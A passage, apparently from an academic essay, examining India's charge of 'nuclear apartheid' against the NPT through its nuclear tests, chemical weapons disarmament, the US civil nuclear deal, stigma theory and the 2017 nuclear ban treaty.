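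Kampani finds four domestic causes instead. The BJP saw the bomb as proof that India had recovered from centuries of invasion and colonial rule. The party also needed votes. It led a fragile coalition of 13 parties that would not pass its religious programme, and polls just after the tests showed more than 90 percent of Indians approved of them. Many of India's security experts regarded nuclear weapons as the mark of a great power, and one compared them to classical music, as the expression of a higher culture. Finally, the nuclear scientists badly needed a success. They had promised 10,000 megawatts of nuclear electricity by 1980, but in 1998 they were producing 1,800, about 2 percent of the country's supply.

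Jaswant Singh's statements give Kampani's argument some support. Soon after the tests, he described the change in Indian policy as a move "from the moralistic to the realistic", but within months he was making a moral case in "Against Nuclear Apartheid".

Still, Kampani explains the timing of the tests better than he explains the grievance. Indians had opposed the NPT long before the BJP took office, and Karp calls this opposition something "on which Indians of every political stripe can agree". He thinks another government might well have tested sooner or later. The BJP could win support by defying the treaty because so many Indians already resented it. The public may have been sincere about the charge even where its leaders were using it to win support.

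Some of the sharpest criticism came from within South Asia. Himal's *Doomsday clock*, written just after the tests, mocks the claim that India was fighting "nuclear apartheid" with an "anti-imperialist" bomb. Its main evidence is a letter from Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee to President Bill Clinton. Vajpayee justified the tests by pointing to China and Pakistan, then offered to work with the United States on disarmament. The essay calls this a "crude anti-China come-hither gesture to Washington". It was odd to ask for sympathy from the most powerful member of the unjust order that the bomb was supposed to oppose. India was also now practising nuclear deterrence, which it had called "abhorrent" for years.

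Pravada's *Nuclear power and human security*, from a Sri Lankan journal, challenges the related hope that a bomb would earn India a permanent seat on the Security Council. All five permanent members have nuclear weapons, but that doesn't mean acquiring them would earn another country a seat. Pravada also points to Brazil and Argentina, which had fairly advanced nuclear programmes and gave them up around the time their military rulers left power. Himal's essay is just as critical of the nuclear powers, and questions whether the United States had ever promoted disarmament. One could accept everything India said about the five powers and still think it was wrong to respond by building its own arsenal.

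### The weapons India did give up

The best evidence that India was sincere is that it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons for every member, including those that already have them. This is close to the kind of rule India had asked for since the 1960s. India signed the convention on 14 January 1993 and was among the first 65 countries to ratify it, in September 1996.

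In June 1997, two months after the convention came into force, India declared a chemical weapons stockpile. IDSA's *India Finishes Destruction of its CW Arsenal* puts it at 1,044 tonnes of sulphur mustard, or mustard gas. India finished destroying it on 16 March 2009, according to *Summary of Verification Activities in 2009* (2010), a report by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose inspectors checked the work. India missed the original 2007 deadline but beat its extended one by six weeks, and it was the third country to finish. By the end of 2009, the United States had destroyed about 69 percent of its most dangerous category of chemical weapons and Russia about 46 percent.

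The OPCW's Director-General praised India's "consistent and unwavering commitment" in his *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2009). India has kept contrasting the Chemical Weapons Convention with the NPT, at least by implication. It told the OPCW that the convention was a "unique, non-discriminatory disarmament instrument" (India, 2021) and later stressed again that members should apply it without discrimination (India, 2025).

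When India was offered a chemical weapons treaty with equal rules for all members, it joined, admitted to having the weapons and destroyed them under inspection. This is evidence that the charge was sincere, since a government using equality only as an excuse could have kept quiet about its mustard gas. China and Pakistan declared no stockpiles, although Chellaney (2009), in *Chemical Weapons*, says others strongly suspected them of having some.

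India's record before 1997 is worse. NTI's *India Chemical Overview* records that India and Pakistan promised each other in 1992 never to develop, produce or acquire chemical weapons. When India signed the convention, it said it had none. According to Chellaney, its later declaration that it did have them surprised even its own armed forces. India told the truth once it belonged to a treaty with compulsory declarations and inspectors, which is a good argument for inspecting all countries equally but gives little reason to trust India's word without inspection.

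India also lost little by giving up mustard gas. Chellaney calls the stockpile "puny" and "militarily insignificant", and less than 2 percent of the material was in artillery shells. India ratified before either China or Pakistan, which suggests it was willing to go first where the weapon mattered little, but it has never offered to give up nuclear weapons first.

Chellaney, a strategic analyst in New Delhi, thinks even this was a mistake. He complains that India paid heavily to destroy its stockpile on time but gained no respect or influence by doing so. Singh had said almost the same about nuclear restraint. IDSA was more positive, and noted that many people credited India's disarmament record with helping it win a nuclear deal with the United States.

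### What the treaty's defenders can say

India's motives do not settle whether the NPT is unfair. Karp writes that most members accept its unfairness as "a trade-off that serves their own and global interests". Two neighbours without nuclear weapons might each build them for fear that the other would, and both would end up poorer and in more danger. A treaty with inspections lets each hold back with some confidence that the other is doing the same. Countries in that position may resent the American and Russian arsenals, but they most want to prevent their neighbours from building their own.

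India fits this argument badly because the treaty recognised China, the neighbour India feared most, as a nuclear-weapon state. India's joining would have required nothing of China. But India would have gained something from Pakistan, which had made its own acceptance of nuclear treaties conditional on India's. By staying out, India kept its freedom to match China but also left Pakistan free to develop nuclear weapons. Karp notes that Indian officials dismissed regional settlements, such as the one between Argentina and Brazil, as irrelevant or even a betrayal of global disarmament. That position seems to have served India badly, since Pakistan answered India's nuclear tests with its own in May 1998.

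The treaty's defenders can also point to consent. States joined the NPT by choice and may withdraw on three months' notice, and India refused to join at all. Black South Africans could neither refuse apartheid nor withdraw from it, so on this point the word "apartheid" seems to me an exaggeration.

But that consent was not entirely free. The Stimson Center describes the American effort to bring countries into the treaty as "persuading and/or coercing", and countries that refused faced restrictions on nuclear trade. The 1978 US law allowed nuclear exports only to countries that opened all their nuclear plants to inspection. India refused and received only one of the last two fuel shipments planned for its American-built reactors at Tarapur. Other suppliers adopted the same condition in the early 1990s. Weiss, who defends these laws, accepts that the decades of lost trade significantly slowed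 India's nuclear power programme.

Some governments may also have joined the treaty without knowing that Israel had nuclear weapons. Weiss relays the suggestion that President Richard Nixon and Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, secretly agreed that Israel would neither admit to having the weapons nor announce that it was staying out of the treaty. Countries that would have refused to sign next to a nuclear-armed Israel could therefore sign without knowing about its weapons.

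The critics' best argument is that the non-nuclear-weapon states gave a permanent legal commitment and received in return a political promise that a new president could drop. When members extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995, the nuclear-weapon states promised "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce their arsenals. In 2000 all the members agreed on 13 practical steps towards disarmament, but the administration of George W. Bush repudiated them soon afterwards. Weiss says this vindicated Singh's complaints.

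The inequality was easier to defend in 1968, as an emergency measure, than it is now that it has no end date. The charge therefore describes what the nuclear-weapon states did with the treaty more fairly than it describes what the treaty's members originally agreed to.

### Race and the "responsible" bomb

The racial part of the charge fits the treaty's text poorly, but it better describes how Western officials and experts talked. In *Orientalism and the Arms Race* (1991), the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson examined how "we" speak about "them" when "they try to behave like us". He developed the argument in "Nuclear Weapons and the Other in the Western Imagination", a 1999 article in *Cultural Anthropology*.

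"Orientalism" is the literary scholar Edward Said's term for a Western habit of picturing the East as the opposite of the West, so that if one is rational and disciplined, the other must be emotional and unstable. Gusterson found the same habit in arguments about which countries could safely have the bomb. He examined four common claims about Third World countries:

- They are too poor to spend money on nuclear weapons.
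- Deterrence between them would be unstable, because they have short borders to cross and small, vulnerable arsenals.
- They lack the technical skill to prevent accidents.
- Their governments are too immature or fanatical to be trusted.

Gusterson applied each claim to the countries making it. The United States also had poor citizens, it had suffered serious accidents with nuclear weapons, and its Cold War missiles could reach their targets within minutes. He argued that if these dangers are good reasons to keep nuclear weapons from some countries, they are also reasons to worry about the countries that already have them. He did not claim that an Indian or Pakistani bomb was safe.

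Some worries about South Asia may still be free of prejudice. Karp argued in 1998 that the Cuban missile crisis had frightened Washington and Moscow into arms control, whereas India and Pakistan had come out of their crises in 1987 and 1990 more confident that they could manage the risk. That claim is about how particular governments behaved, so it can be checked against events. A year after their nuclear tests, the two countries fought a war in the mountains around Kargil. Gusterson's objection applies when a critic treats such behaviour as natural to one group of countries and as a lapse in another.

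The political scientist Shampa Biswas examines the charge in "'Nuclear Apartheid' as Political Position: Race as a Postcolonial Resource?" (*Alternatives*, 2001). She takes seriously the idea that the nuclear order is a racial hierarchy, in which fear of proliferation is largely fear of certain kinds of people having the bomb. But she also examines how the BJP used the charge as a political resource. It let the party present India as a single people wronged by Western racism, while the party's own Hindu nationalism treated India's Muslims as outsiders.

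Biswas's argument explains why it is hard to give a single verdict on the charge. The order could be unfair even if the BJP had selfish reasons for calling it racist. And if it was racist, an Indian bomb would not necessarily make it less so, since the bomb would move one country up and leave the rest where they were. Biswas called herself "a nuclear abolitionist" in a Jadaliyya interview introducing her 2014 book *Nuclear Desire*. The Rising Powers Initiative summarises the book as arguing that even well-meant work against proliferation draws attention away from the hierarchy.

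### What India did once it was let in

If India wanted to end the nuclear hierarchy, an offer of special treatment should not have satisfied it. It received such an offer in July 2005, when President Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced that they would work towards full civil nuclear trade. The United States changed its law to allow this. In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rule that buyers other than the five recognised nuclear-weapon states must accept inspection of all their nuclear plants, and Congress approved the agreement the following month.

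Under the deal, India separated its civilian plants from its military ones and opened only the civilian ones to inspectors. It alone decides which future plants count as civilian. India could now import fuel for its power reactors, so it could save all its own uranium for weapons. Supporters argued that the deal capped the weapons programme, since another test would probably end the trade. Weiss disagrees, pointing out that India could still test whenever it wished and kept its entire breeder programme, which produces plutonium, away from inspectors.

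Indians disagreed about whether the deal would end nuclear apartheid or legitimize it. In July 2008 *The Hindu* ran the headline "Accord will help end nuclear apartheid". Three years earlier the journalist Praful Bidwai, a longtime opponent of the bomb, had titled his article on the deal "Sanctifying atomic apartheid". Both titles make sense if "apartheid" meant India's exclusion in the first and the division between nuclear haves and have-nots in the second.

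On the facts, Bidwai had the better case. The suppliers insisted that the exemption set no precedent and were reluctant to offer Pakistan or Israel the same. India had also gained an advantage over countries that had kept the rules. Brazil, which gave up its nuclear programme and joined the NPT, must open all its nuclear material to inspection, while India, which refused to join and built a bomb, can choose what to open. As *The Times of India* put it in 2007, someone had decided to let India "have its cake and eat it too". Weiss adds that each such exception makes it harder to tell Iran, a member of the treaty, that it may not enrich uranium.

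India had been shifting its language in this direction since before the deal. In May 2000 Singh, by then foreign minister, told parliament that India could not join the NPT as a non-nuclear-weapon state, but that its policies were "consistent with the key provisions of NPT that apply to nuclear weapon states", such as the ban on giving weapons to others. He was now judging India by the duties of the privileged states. Weiss objects that India did not meet even that standard, because the five recognized nuclear-weapon states had renounced further tests and at least four of them had stopped making plutonium for weapons.

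India also changed its mind about export controls, which it had long seen as a way of keeping poorer countries behind. NTI dates the shift to the talks with Washington after the 1998 tests. India joined three of the four main groups that coordinate such controls between 2016 and 2018. In 2016 it also applied to the fourth, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which had been created in response to India's own 1974 test. China objected that India was not a member of the NPT.

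Admission did not bring India full equality. It had become an exception to the rule, a less secure position than being one of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. In 2009 the G8 group of leading economies agreed not to sell enrichment or reprocessing technology to countries outside the NPT, and some Indians denounced this as a betrayal of the deal. Peace Science Digest's *What does Masculinity and East/West thinking have to do with Nuclear Weapons?* summarises a 2014 study by R. Das of how American and Indian officials talked about nuclear matters after 2001. Das found that they presented both countries as rational and responsible, yet still marked India as a non-Western state that might be neither.

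### The ban India did not join

In 2017 India had the chance to help write an equal rule for nuclear weapons. That year 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons for every member. India had abstained in the UN vote to begin the negotiations and did not attend them. Afterwards it said it could not be a party to the treaty and would not be bound by it. The other eight nuclear-armed states also stayed out.

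India has a reasonable defence. It had always asked for universal disarmament, and a ban without China and Pakistan would have left it disarmed beside two nuclear-armed rivals. The chemical convention was different because the United States and Russia, with by far the largest stockpiles, had joined. Ritchie (2022) notes in *A contestation of nuclear ontologies* that explanations of the dispute over the 2017 treaty tend to centre on this kind of security problem. But every nuclear-armed state can make the same defence, and India had spent decades refusing to accept it from the five recognised nuclear-weapon states.

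It also doesn't explain why India missed the talks. The Netherlands, a NATO member, took part and then voted against the text, so attending did not commit a government to signing. India could have attended and argued for the timetable and inspections it had always wanted. India said it preferred to negotiate in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where any nuclear-armed state could block disarmament, just as India had blocked the test ban in 1996.

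India probably did want the hierarchy abolished, in that it would have chosen a world with no nuclear weapons over one in which only others had them. Nobody ever offered it a world without nuclear weapons, so this is a guess. When India had to choose between a higher place in the hierarchy and continued exclusion, it took the higher place and then campaigned against the hierarchy with much less urgency. Abolition would also have required more of India than in Trivedi's day, because it now had an arsenal to give up.

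India had long asked the nuclear powers for a disarmament timetable, so in 2010 Weiss proposed, as a modest test, that India name a date by which it would permanently stop nuclear testing and stop making plutonium for weapons. India has not conducted a nuclear test since 1998, but it has never named such a date.

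## Why do some bans look like a hierarchy and others not?

India joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and destroyed its stockpile, but it has refused to join the NPT for more than half a century. The convention condemns chemical weapons no matter which state has them, whereas the NPT mainly condemns states that seek nuclear weapons after others already have them. Research on stigma between states helps explain why latecomers resent this treatment so much.

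### How states stigmatise one another

In 1963 the sociologist Erving Goffman described a stigma as an attribute that is "deeply discrediting" to the person who has it. Adler-Nissen (2014), in *Stigma Management in International Relations*, applies his idea to governments. Following later sociologists, she breaks the process into four parts. For a country that has just tested a nuclear bomb, they might look like this:

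1. **Labelling:** Other states single out one difference, in this case the test.
2. **Stereotyping:** They connect it with bad character, such as recklessness.
3. **Separation:** They divide the world into "us", the responsible states, and "them".
4. **Loss of status:** The offender suffers for it, for example through sanctions.

A stigma also needs an audience. Adler-Nissen calls the states that try to impose the stigma the "audience of normals". This group forms around a particular case and may fail to persuade anyone else. She describes three ways the condemned state can respond.

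West Germany accepted the judgement on its Nazi past and sought the approval of the countries that had condemned it. When a far-right party entered Austria's government in 2000, the other 14 members of the European Union cut diplomatic contacts. Austria denied that it deserved the stigma. Similar parties existed across Europe, some smaller members sympathised with Austria, and the 14 gave up after seven months with the party still in office. Cuba turned the stigma into a source of pride. The United States tried for decades to isolate it, but in 2009 the UN General Assembly condemned the American embargo by 187 votes to 3. Adler-Nissen concludes that the United States had made itself the transgressor.

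A state is more likely to accept a stigma if it shares the underlying norm and respects whoever is judging it. Power matters too, because a country recovering from war can rarely risk defying its donors, while a very strong one can ignore them.

States that condemn a weapon but keep it themselves have trouble saying what sets the condemned state apart. The United States and India both have nuclear weapons, so critics who single out India need to point to some other difference, such as the date of its first test or the character of its government. Goffman thought a stigma attached to what someone is would be harder to shed than one attached to what they do. A ban with permanent exceptions shifts the stigma from conduct towards identity, because it treats the same conduct as acceptable in some states and shameful in others. The stigmatized state can then dismiss the judgement as a claim to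 higher rank.

The judgement may still be correct. A smoker who tells a teenager not to start gives good advice, but is badly placed to make smoking seem shameful.

The political scientist Ayşe Zarakol explains why latecomers to international society are especially alert to hierarchy. Her 2011 book, which Adler-Nissen summarises, follows Turkey, Japan and Russia as they joined a society of states that the West had already organised. The West treated them as backward, and their own elites came to believe they were. In *What made the modern world hang together* (2014), Zarakol argues that a state may privately agree that a norm is good but publicly reject it and refuse to comply, because it is acutely aware of who wrote it.

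This fits India well before 1998, when it called nuclear weapons abhorrent but also refused to join the NPT, the main treaty against their spread. It fits India afterwards too. Zarakol (2018) argues in *Sovereign equality as misrecognition* that social hierarchies are very stable, partly because stigma traps those at the bottom in their role. A state that wants the approval of those above it has a reason to seek a higher rank without challenging the ranking itself, as India did when it accepted its nuclear deal with the United States. But stigma doesn't explain everything, since Pakistan would have wanted a bomb after India's tests no matter who had written the NPT.

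### Use, possession and acquisition

A restraint norm can attach its stigma to using a weapon, to possessing it or to acquiring it for the first time.

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war but let every country keep them. The norm against using nuclear weapons, which scholars call the "nuclear taboo", also restricts use but not possession. Countries that have the weapons comply by not using them, while countries without them give up nothing and gain some safety. Such a norm leaves holders with an advantage, but it doesn't stop other countries from acquiring the same weapons.

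A stigma on possessing a technology puts most of the burden on those who already have it, because they have something to destroy. If everyone complies, the gap between those who have it and those who don't disappears.

A stigma on acquisition by newcomers falls only on states without the weapon. To define who counts as a newcomer, the drafters need a date or a list of names. Of the three, only this one builds a hierarchy into the rule itself, and the hierarchy is permanent unless another rule ends it.

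Christopher Ford, who is sceptical of complaints of unfairness, observes in the Hudson Institute's *Haves and Have Nots* that people argue about nuclear weapons in moral terms far more than about other technologies that only some countries have. One reason may be that treaties preserve few of those other gaps. The United States has many more aircraft carriers than India, but no treaty forbids India to build more.

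A new stigma on acquiring a technology can develop without a new treaty, as it has with uranium enrichment. Arms controllers want fewer countries to have enrichment plants because the plants can also make bomb material. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates permanently gave up enrichment in return for nuclear trade with the United States. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald writes in *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2013) that advocates of nonproliferation called this deal the "gold standard". But to many non-nuclear states it looked like the haves "pulling up the drawbridge behind them". When the IAEA approved an international fuel bank as an alternative to national enrichment plants, Iran's ambassador called it "nuclear apartheid".

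South Korea also objected, although it was an American ally protected by American nuclear weapons. Its leaders asked why Washington allowed Japan to enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel but would not let South Korea do so. They compared their country with a neighbour of similar standing, not with the five nuclear-weapon states. So a rule can look like a hierarchy even to a rich country that is an ally of those who made it.

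### Six sets of rules compared

The table compares six sets of rules on five features. In it, the Nuclear Suppliers Group represents all the exporters' clubs. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators.

| Rules | Cut-off date | Equal duties? | Deadline for holders | Who inspects whom | Who writes the rules |
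|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT (1968) | 1 January 1967, which fixes who may keep the bomb | No | None | The IAEA inspects non-nuclear-weapon states; the other five choose what to open | US and Soviet drafts, negotiated in Geneva; each of the five can veto amendments |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | None | Yes | Nine months | No inspectors; complaints go to the Security Council | US and Soviet drafts, negotiated in Geneva |
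| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | None | Yes | Ten years, with extensions | The OPCW inspects all members | The Conference on Disarmament, by consensus |
| Nuclear ban treaty (2017) | 7 July 2017, which adds duties for holders | Same bans for all, extra duties for holders | Ten years, with a possible extension | The IAEA inspects all members; a body they choose checks disarmament | Mostly non-nuclear states; two-thirds of members can adopt amendments |
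| Nuclear Suppliers Group (1975) | Takes over the NPT's | No | None | The IAEA inspects buyers | The suppliers, by consensus |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | None; developing countries qualify for delay by low use per person | Same goal, with more time for developing countries | Yes; 1996 for CFCs in developed countries, 2010 in developing ones | No inspectors; countries report their own figures | All members; tighter schedules need majorities of both developed and developing countries |

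The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the NPT to the Geneva disarmament committee, and four years later they did the same with the Biological Weapons Convention. India refused the NPT but joined the biological convention in 1974, the year of its first nuclear test. This suggests that governments will accept a rule written mainly by the great powers if it also binds the great powers.

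The comparison is not perfect, since few governments thought germ weapons would make them secure or win them respect. Equal duties also did not guarantee that every member would comply. Tannenwald notes that the chemical and biological treaties each apply the same verification procedures to all their members, but the biological convention has hardly any. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret weapons programme.

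The suppliers' group looks the most like a hierarchy on almost every feature. Tannenwald calls it an "export control cartel", and its rules affect buyers who had no say in them. But such groups can admit new members, as three of the main export-control groups eventually did with India, while a country that missed the NPT's cutoff date can't do anything about it.

### How the 2017 treaty stigmatises the holders

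The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons moves the stigma from acquiring nuclear weapons to possessing them. Under Article 1, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), each member promises "never under any circumstances" to develop, test, make, possess, use or threaten to use them. Members also may not host another country's nuclear weapons or encourage anyone to do what the treaty forbids. The article therefore also covers countries that rely on an ally's nuclear weapons. Jaswant Singh had complained that the NPT left those countries alone.

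A nuclear-armed state can join the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons before it disarms, but it must immediately take its weapons off operational status and destroy them under a binding plan with a time limit. The members set that limit at ten years when they first met, in 2022.

Like the NPT, the treaty has a cutoff date, but former holders of nuclear weapons would face the heaviest inspections, whereas the NPT gives the earliest holders the lightest. Any state that had nuclear weapons after 7 July 2017, the day the treaty was adopted, must let inspectors verify that its programme is gone and accept safeguards strong enough to give credible assurance that it has no undeclared nuclear material. A state that never had the bomb only has to keep its existing safeguards or, if it has none, accept the IAEA's standard agreement.

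By November 2026, 101 of the world's 197 states, just over half, had signed or joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026). All 54 African states support the treaty, though some have not yet signed it. Its members held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. Xolisa Mabhongo of South Africa, which had given up its own nuclear weapons, chaired the conference.

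The conference's final declaration condemned the "fallacy" of nuclear deterrence, as Jiji Press reported in *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, told delegates there was "no such thing as the responsible management of a genocidal capability," according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). Both statements attack the idea of a responsible nuclear power. That idea lets a state with nuclear weapons condemn newcomers without condemning itself.

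None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the treaty, and Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) reports that all nine stayed away from the conference. The most obvious reason is that the ban requires much more of them than of other states. Ireland gives up a weapon it never wanted, while France would give up one it regards as the basis of its security. The treaty came into force after 50 ratifications from any countries, so a nuclear-armed state that joined would have no assurance that its rivals would follow.

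Nuclear-armed states also reject the judgment of the countries that want to ban their weapons. On the day the nuclear weapons ban treaty was adopted, Britain, France and the United States declared, "We do not intend to sign, ratify or ever become party to it" (TASS's *UK, US, France not to sign nuclear weapons ban treaty*). They said it disregarded the realities of international security. India had made a similar objection to the NPT, which it thought other countries had designed without regard for India's security. But India faced decades of restrictions on nuclear trade for refusing to join, while the ban treaty's members have no comparable way to punish the United States.

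In Adler-Nissen's terms, the three Western powers have responded more like Austria than like Cuba. They still say they want a world without nuclear weapons, most recently in France's *Explanation of vote* (2025) on behalf of all three, but they deny that keeping their weapons for now makes them offenders.

Nuclear-armed states also have allies that support their keeping the weapons. The Ban Monitor counts 33 "umbrella" states, which rely on an ally's nuclear weapons, and 29 of them are in Europe. A British government that keeps its bomb can therefore expect approval from most of the governments whose opinion it values. So far, the states whose disapproval would hurt most have not joined the ban treaty. The Ban Monitor argues that every new member adds to the pressure for disarmament, which may be true over decades.

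NTI's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* reports that opponents consider the ban treaty divisive and argue that it could undermine the NPT. The ban treaty's text gives little support to the second objection, since it releases nobody from the NPT and requires members to keep the safeguards they already have. The first objection is fair, but nuclear-armed states and the rest were divided long before the treaty was adopted in 2017.

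Because the treaty's ban is equal, it also makes it easier to tell whether a government that complains of "nuclear apartheid" wants equal rules or fewer rules for itself. South Africa ratified the treaty in 2019. Brazil signed on the first day but had not ratified by March 2026. Iran voted for the text in 2017 but still had not signed, although it had been denouncing nuclear apartheid since 2005.

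### Unequal rules that most states accepted

The NPT fits poorly with the idea that stigmatizing newcomers provokes rejection, because almost every country has joined it. Craig and Ruzicka (2013) describe nonproliferation as a "mostly uncontroversial" cause in *The Nonproliferation Complex*.

Tannenwald argues that states will tolerate unequal rules if there is "a principled basis for the inequality". In the NPT, that basis was the five nuclear-weapon states' promise to disarm. On this view, the non-nuclear states joined what she calls a "transformation regime", in which the inequality was meant to be temporary. They now suspect that it has become a "status quo regime", which manages the inequality for the benefit of the five. She writes that the date when the inequality ends "may be distant, but it cannot be nonexistent".

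The bargaining at the 2026 NPT review conference suggests that this suspicion is reasonable. An early draft of the final document included the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not mean possessing the weapons indefinitely, which is close to a definition of Tannenwald's transformation regime. A later draft kept the references to the disarmament article but dropped that principle, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*. The conference failed, so neither draft took effect.

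Tannenwald points out that many complaints about the NPT's fairness come from countries that are not trying to get the bomb, though some critics call talk of justice only a cover for states that want it. She also recognises that the treaty has survived for decades despite these complaints, and that most members still think it serves their interests. Hamidi adds that non-nuclear states helped create the division between the two classes. At Geneva they used the label "non-nuclear" to act as a group and gain influence, which reinforced the division. We can therefore infer from acceptance of the NPT that most states preferred it to having no treaty, but much less about whether they thought it fair.

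The Montreal Protocol also treats countries unequally, but it favours latecomers, and every state has joined it. Rich countries had produced most of the ozone-depleting chemicals, so they had to cut first, while developing countries that used little per person could wait ten years.

Even so, India and China stayed out at first, objecting to being asked to pay for a problem others had caused. Under the original text, countries could tighten the schedule only with a two-thirds vote that also represented at least half of all consumption, which gave the heaviest users a great deal of power. In 1990 the members replaced that test with a requirement for separate majorities of developed and developing countries. They also created a fund to pay developing countries' costs, run by a committee on which each group has seven seats. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

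The ozone case was easier than the nuclear one in an important way, because substitutes for CFCs were becoming available and nobody's survival depended on keeping the old chemicals. Still, it shows that unequal duties don't have to look like a hierarchy. It helps if those who are ahead do more and everyone is due to end up under the same rule.

### Equal rules that still drew complaints

Formal equality has not always prevented complaints either. The Chemical Weapons Convention binds every member alike, but Egypt has never signed it. Egypt objects to the whole set of rules in its region, where Israel has nuclear weapons and remains outside the NPT, and Egyptian officials see little reason to accept another ban while that continues. They also judge new treaties by what happened under earlier ones. Tannenwald quotes an Egyptian ambassador who said that, under the NPT, Middle Eastern states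 felt "tricked into giving concessions for promises that never materialized."

Other developing countries joined the chemical treaty but objected to the Australia Group, a club of mostly Western exporters formed in 1985 to control the sale of chemicals that could be used in weapons. Its members kept restricting sales even to countries that had joined the treaty and accepted inspectors. The critics wanted the treaty, which applied the same rules to all its members, to replace the group. Their complaint fits the five features well because it targeted the arrangement in which suppliers wrote the rules for buyers.

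The hardest cases for the five-feature comparison are bans that apply equally to everyone but preserve existing advantages. The 1996 test ban set the same rules for all states, but, as India complained, it came after some had already done most of their testing, which gave them an advantage.

Pakistan has made a similar objection to a proposed treaty to ban the production of fissile material for weapons. The ban would apply to everyone but leave existing stockpiles alone, and India's civil nuclear deal had given India more room to build up its stockpile. Pakistan said the suppliers' "discriminatory waiver" for India would widen the gap between the two countries' stockpiles, and it used the consensus rule in the Conference on Disarmament to block negotiations.

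In 1967 V.C. Trivedi had presented almost exactly this kind of rule as the fair alternative to the NPT. Pakistan expected its rival to be ahead when production stopped, so it saw the rule as a way of making that lead permanent.

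## Did disarmament by nuclear states win support for nonproliferation?

According to the linkage argument, if states resent the NPT because five members keep the bomb, disarmament by those five should make the others more willing to help stop the bomb from spreading. The argument matters for any norm of restraint on a technology, because it predicts that those who have the technology can win cooperation by giving something up.

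### Why disarmament might help

Reciprocity is the simplest reason to expect disarmament to affect support for nonproliferation. Non-nuclear states gave up the bomb partly in return for a promise of disarmament talks, and a country that thinks the nuclear states have broken that promise may do less itself. Knopf (2012), in *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation*, calls any effect on a country's own decision to build weapons a direct link. The link is indirect when a country doesn't want the bomb but won't help enforce the rules. It might, for example, refuse the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives IAEA inspectors wider access.

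Fairness can affect support for nonproliferation even where reciprocity doesn't, because people sometimes harm their own interests to resist unequal treatment. A few months after India's tests, Perkovich (1998) wrote in *Think Again*, "Nothing in politics animates people as much as perceived inequity and unfairness." He predicted that many countries would stop supporting a regime that kept the division between haves and have-nots. That has not obviously happened, since North Korea is still the only member to have announced its withdrawal. If unfairness has weakened support, it has led to grudging cooperation, which is much harder to measure than withdrawal.

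Disarmament might also lower the prestige of nuclear weapons. Thomas Graham, who led the American effort to extend the NPT in 1995, argued with Shaw in *Nearing a Fork in the Road* (1998) that a government that finds broad uses for nuclear weapons can't expect others to see them as useless. Their example was the India–Pakistan war of 1971, when Washington sent a nuclear-capable naval force into the Bay of Bengal. They thought India may have concluded that only nuclear powers counted in a crisis. Perkovich quotes a Bharatiya Janata Party spokesman in 1993: "An Indian will talk straight and walk straight when we have the bomb." If prestige is the problem, what nuclear states say about their weapons may matter more than how many they have.

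Finally, disarmament could remove an excuse. A government that wants the bomb, or wants to protect a friend that does, can point to the five powers' arsenals. Disarmament might not change that government's mind, but it would weaken the case it makes to other countries. Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, observes that elites in Washington and New Delhi found disarmament easy to endorse while doing so had little practical effect. After the 1998 tests, the director of India's Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses said India could now be "somewhat more relaxed about the need for universal disarmament", so for him, at least, the demand had been tied to India's lack of a bomb.

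### The case that security decides

Sceptics think governments base their decisions about nuclear weapons on their enemies and allies. On this view, the NPT records choices that states had already made for other reasons. Hamidi quotes the political scientist Richard Betts, who wrote that treaties "are effects of nonproliferation, not causes of it".

The case of South Africa, the only country to build its own nuclear weapons and then give them up, supports the sceptics. *Birth of a norm champion* (Onderco and Van Wyk, 2019) traces the decision through archives and interviews. The apartheid government had built its bombs while isolated abroad and fighting Soviet- and Cuban-backed forces in Angola. An agreement in December 1988 took Cuban troops out of the region, and Soviet support for Pretoria's enemies then dwindled. President F.W. de Klerk ordered the weapons dismantled in February 1990,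 when officials also expected the African National Congress (ANC) to take power. In this account, the decision did not depend on whether Washington or Moscow was disarming.

Scheinman (2021) lists other explanations for why so few countries have the bomb, including cooperation between the major powers, American promises to defend allies, and the nonproliferation norm itself. Some sceptics go further and predict that American cuts would frighten allies into building their own weapons. Knopf led a research project on American defence promises and found that allies paid little attention to the size of the American arsenal. They judged the promises by the quality of their relationship with the United States, including how closely the two militaries worked together and whether Washington consulted them.

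History since the Cold War can be used to support either side. *Disarmament Versus Nonproliferation?*, a sceptical essay from the New Paradigms Forum, points out that proliferation problems got worse over two decades in which the superpowers' arsenals were "plummeting". But Graham and Shaw list seven countries that renounced nuclear weapons by joining the NPT in the same period, among them South Africa, Ukraine, Argentina and Brazil. The end of the Cold War probably helped cause both the cuts and many of the renunciations, so the timing alone is weak evidence that one led to the other.

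### What the studies can show

To try to settle the matter, Knopf grouped the possible reasons for and against a link under security, institutions, norms, domestic politics and psychology, then compared the two sides. The security argument rules out a link for some countries but creates one for others. The Belfer Center's *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress*, a summary of the work, gives the example of India. Sceptics say the five powers' arsenals are irrelevant because countries build bombs in response to regional rivals, but India's regional rival was China, one of the five.

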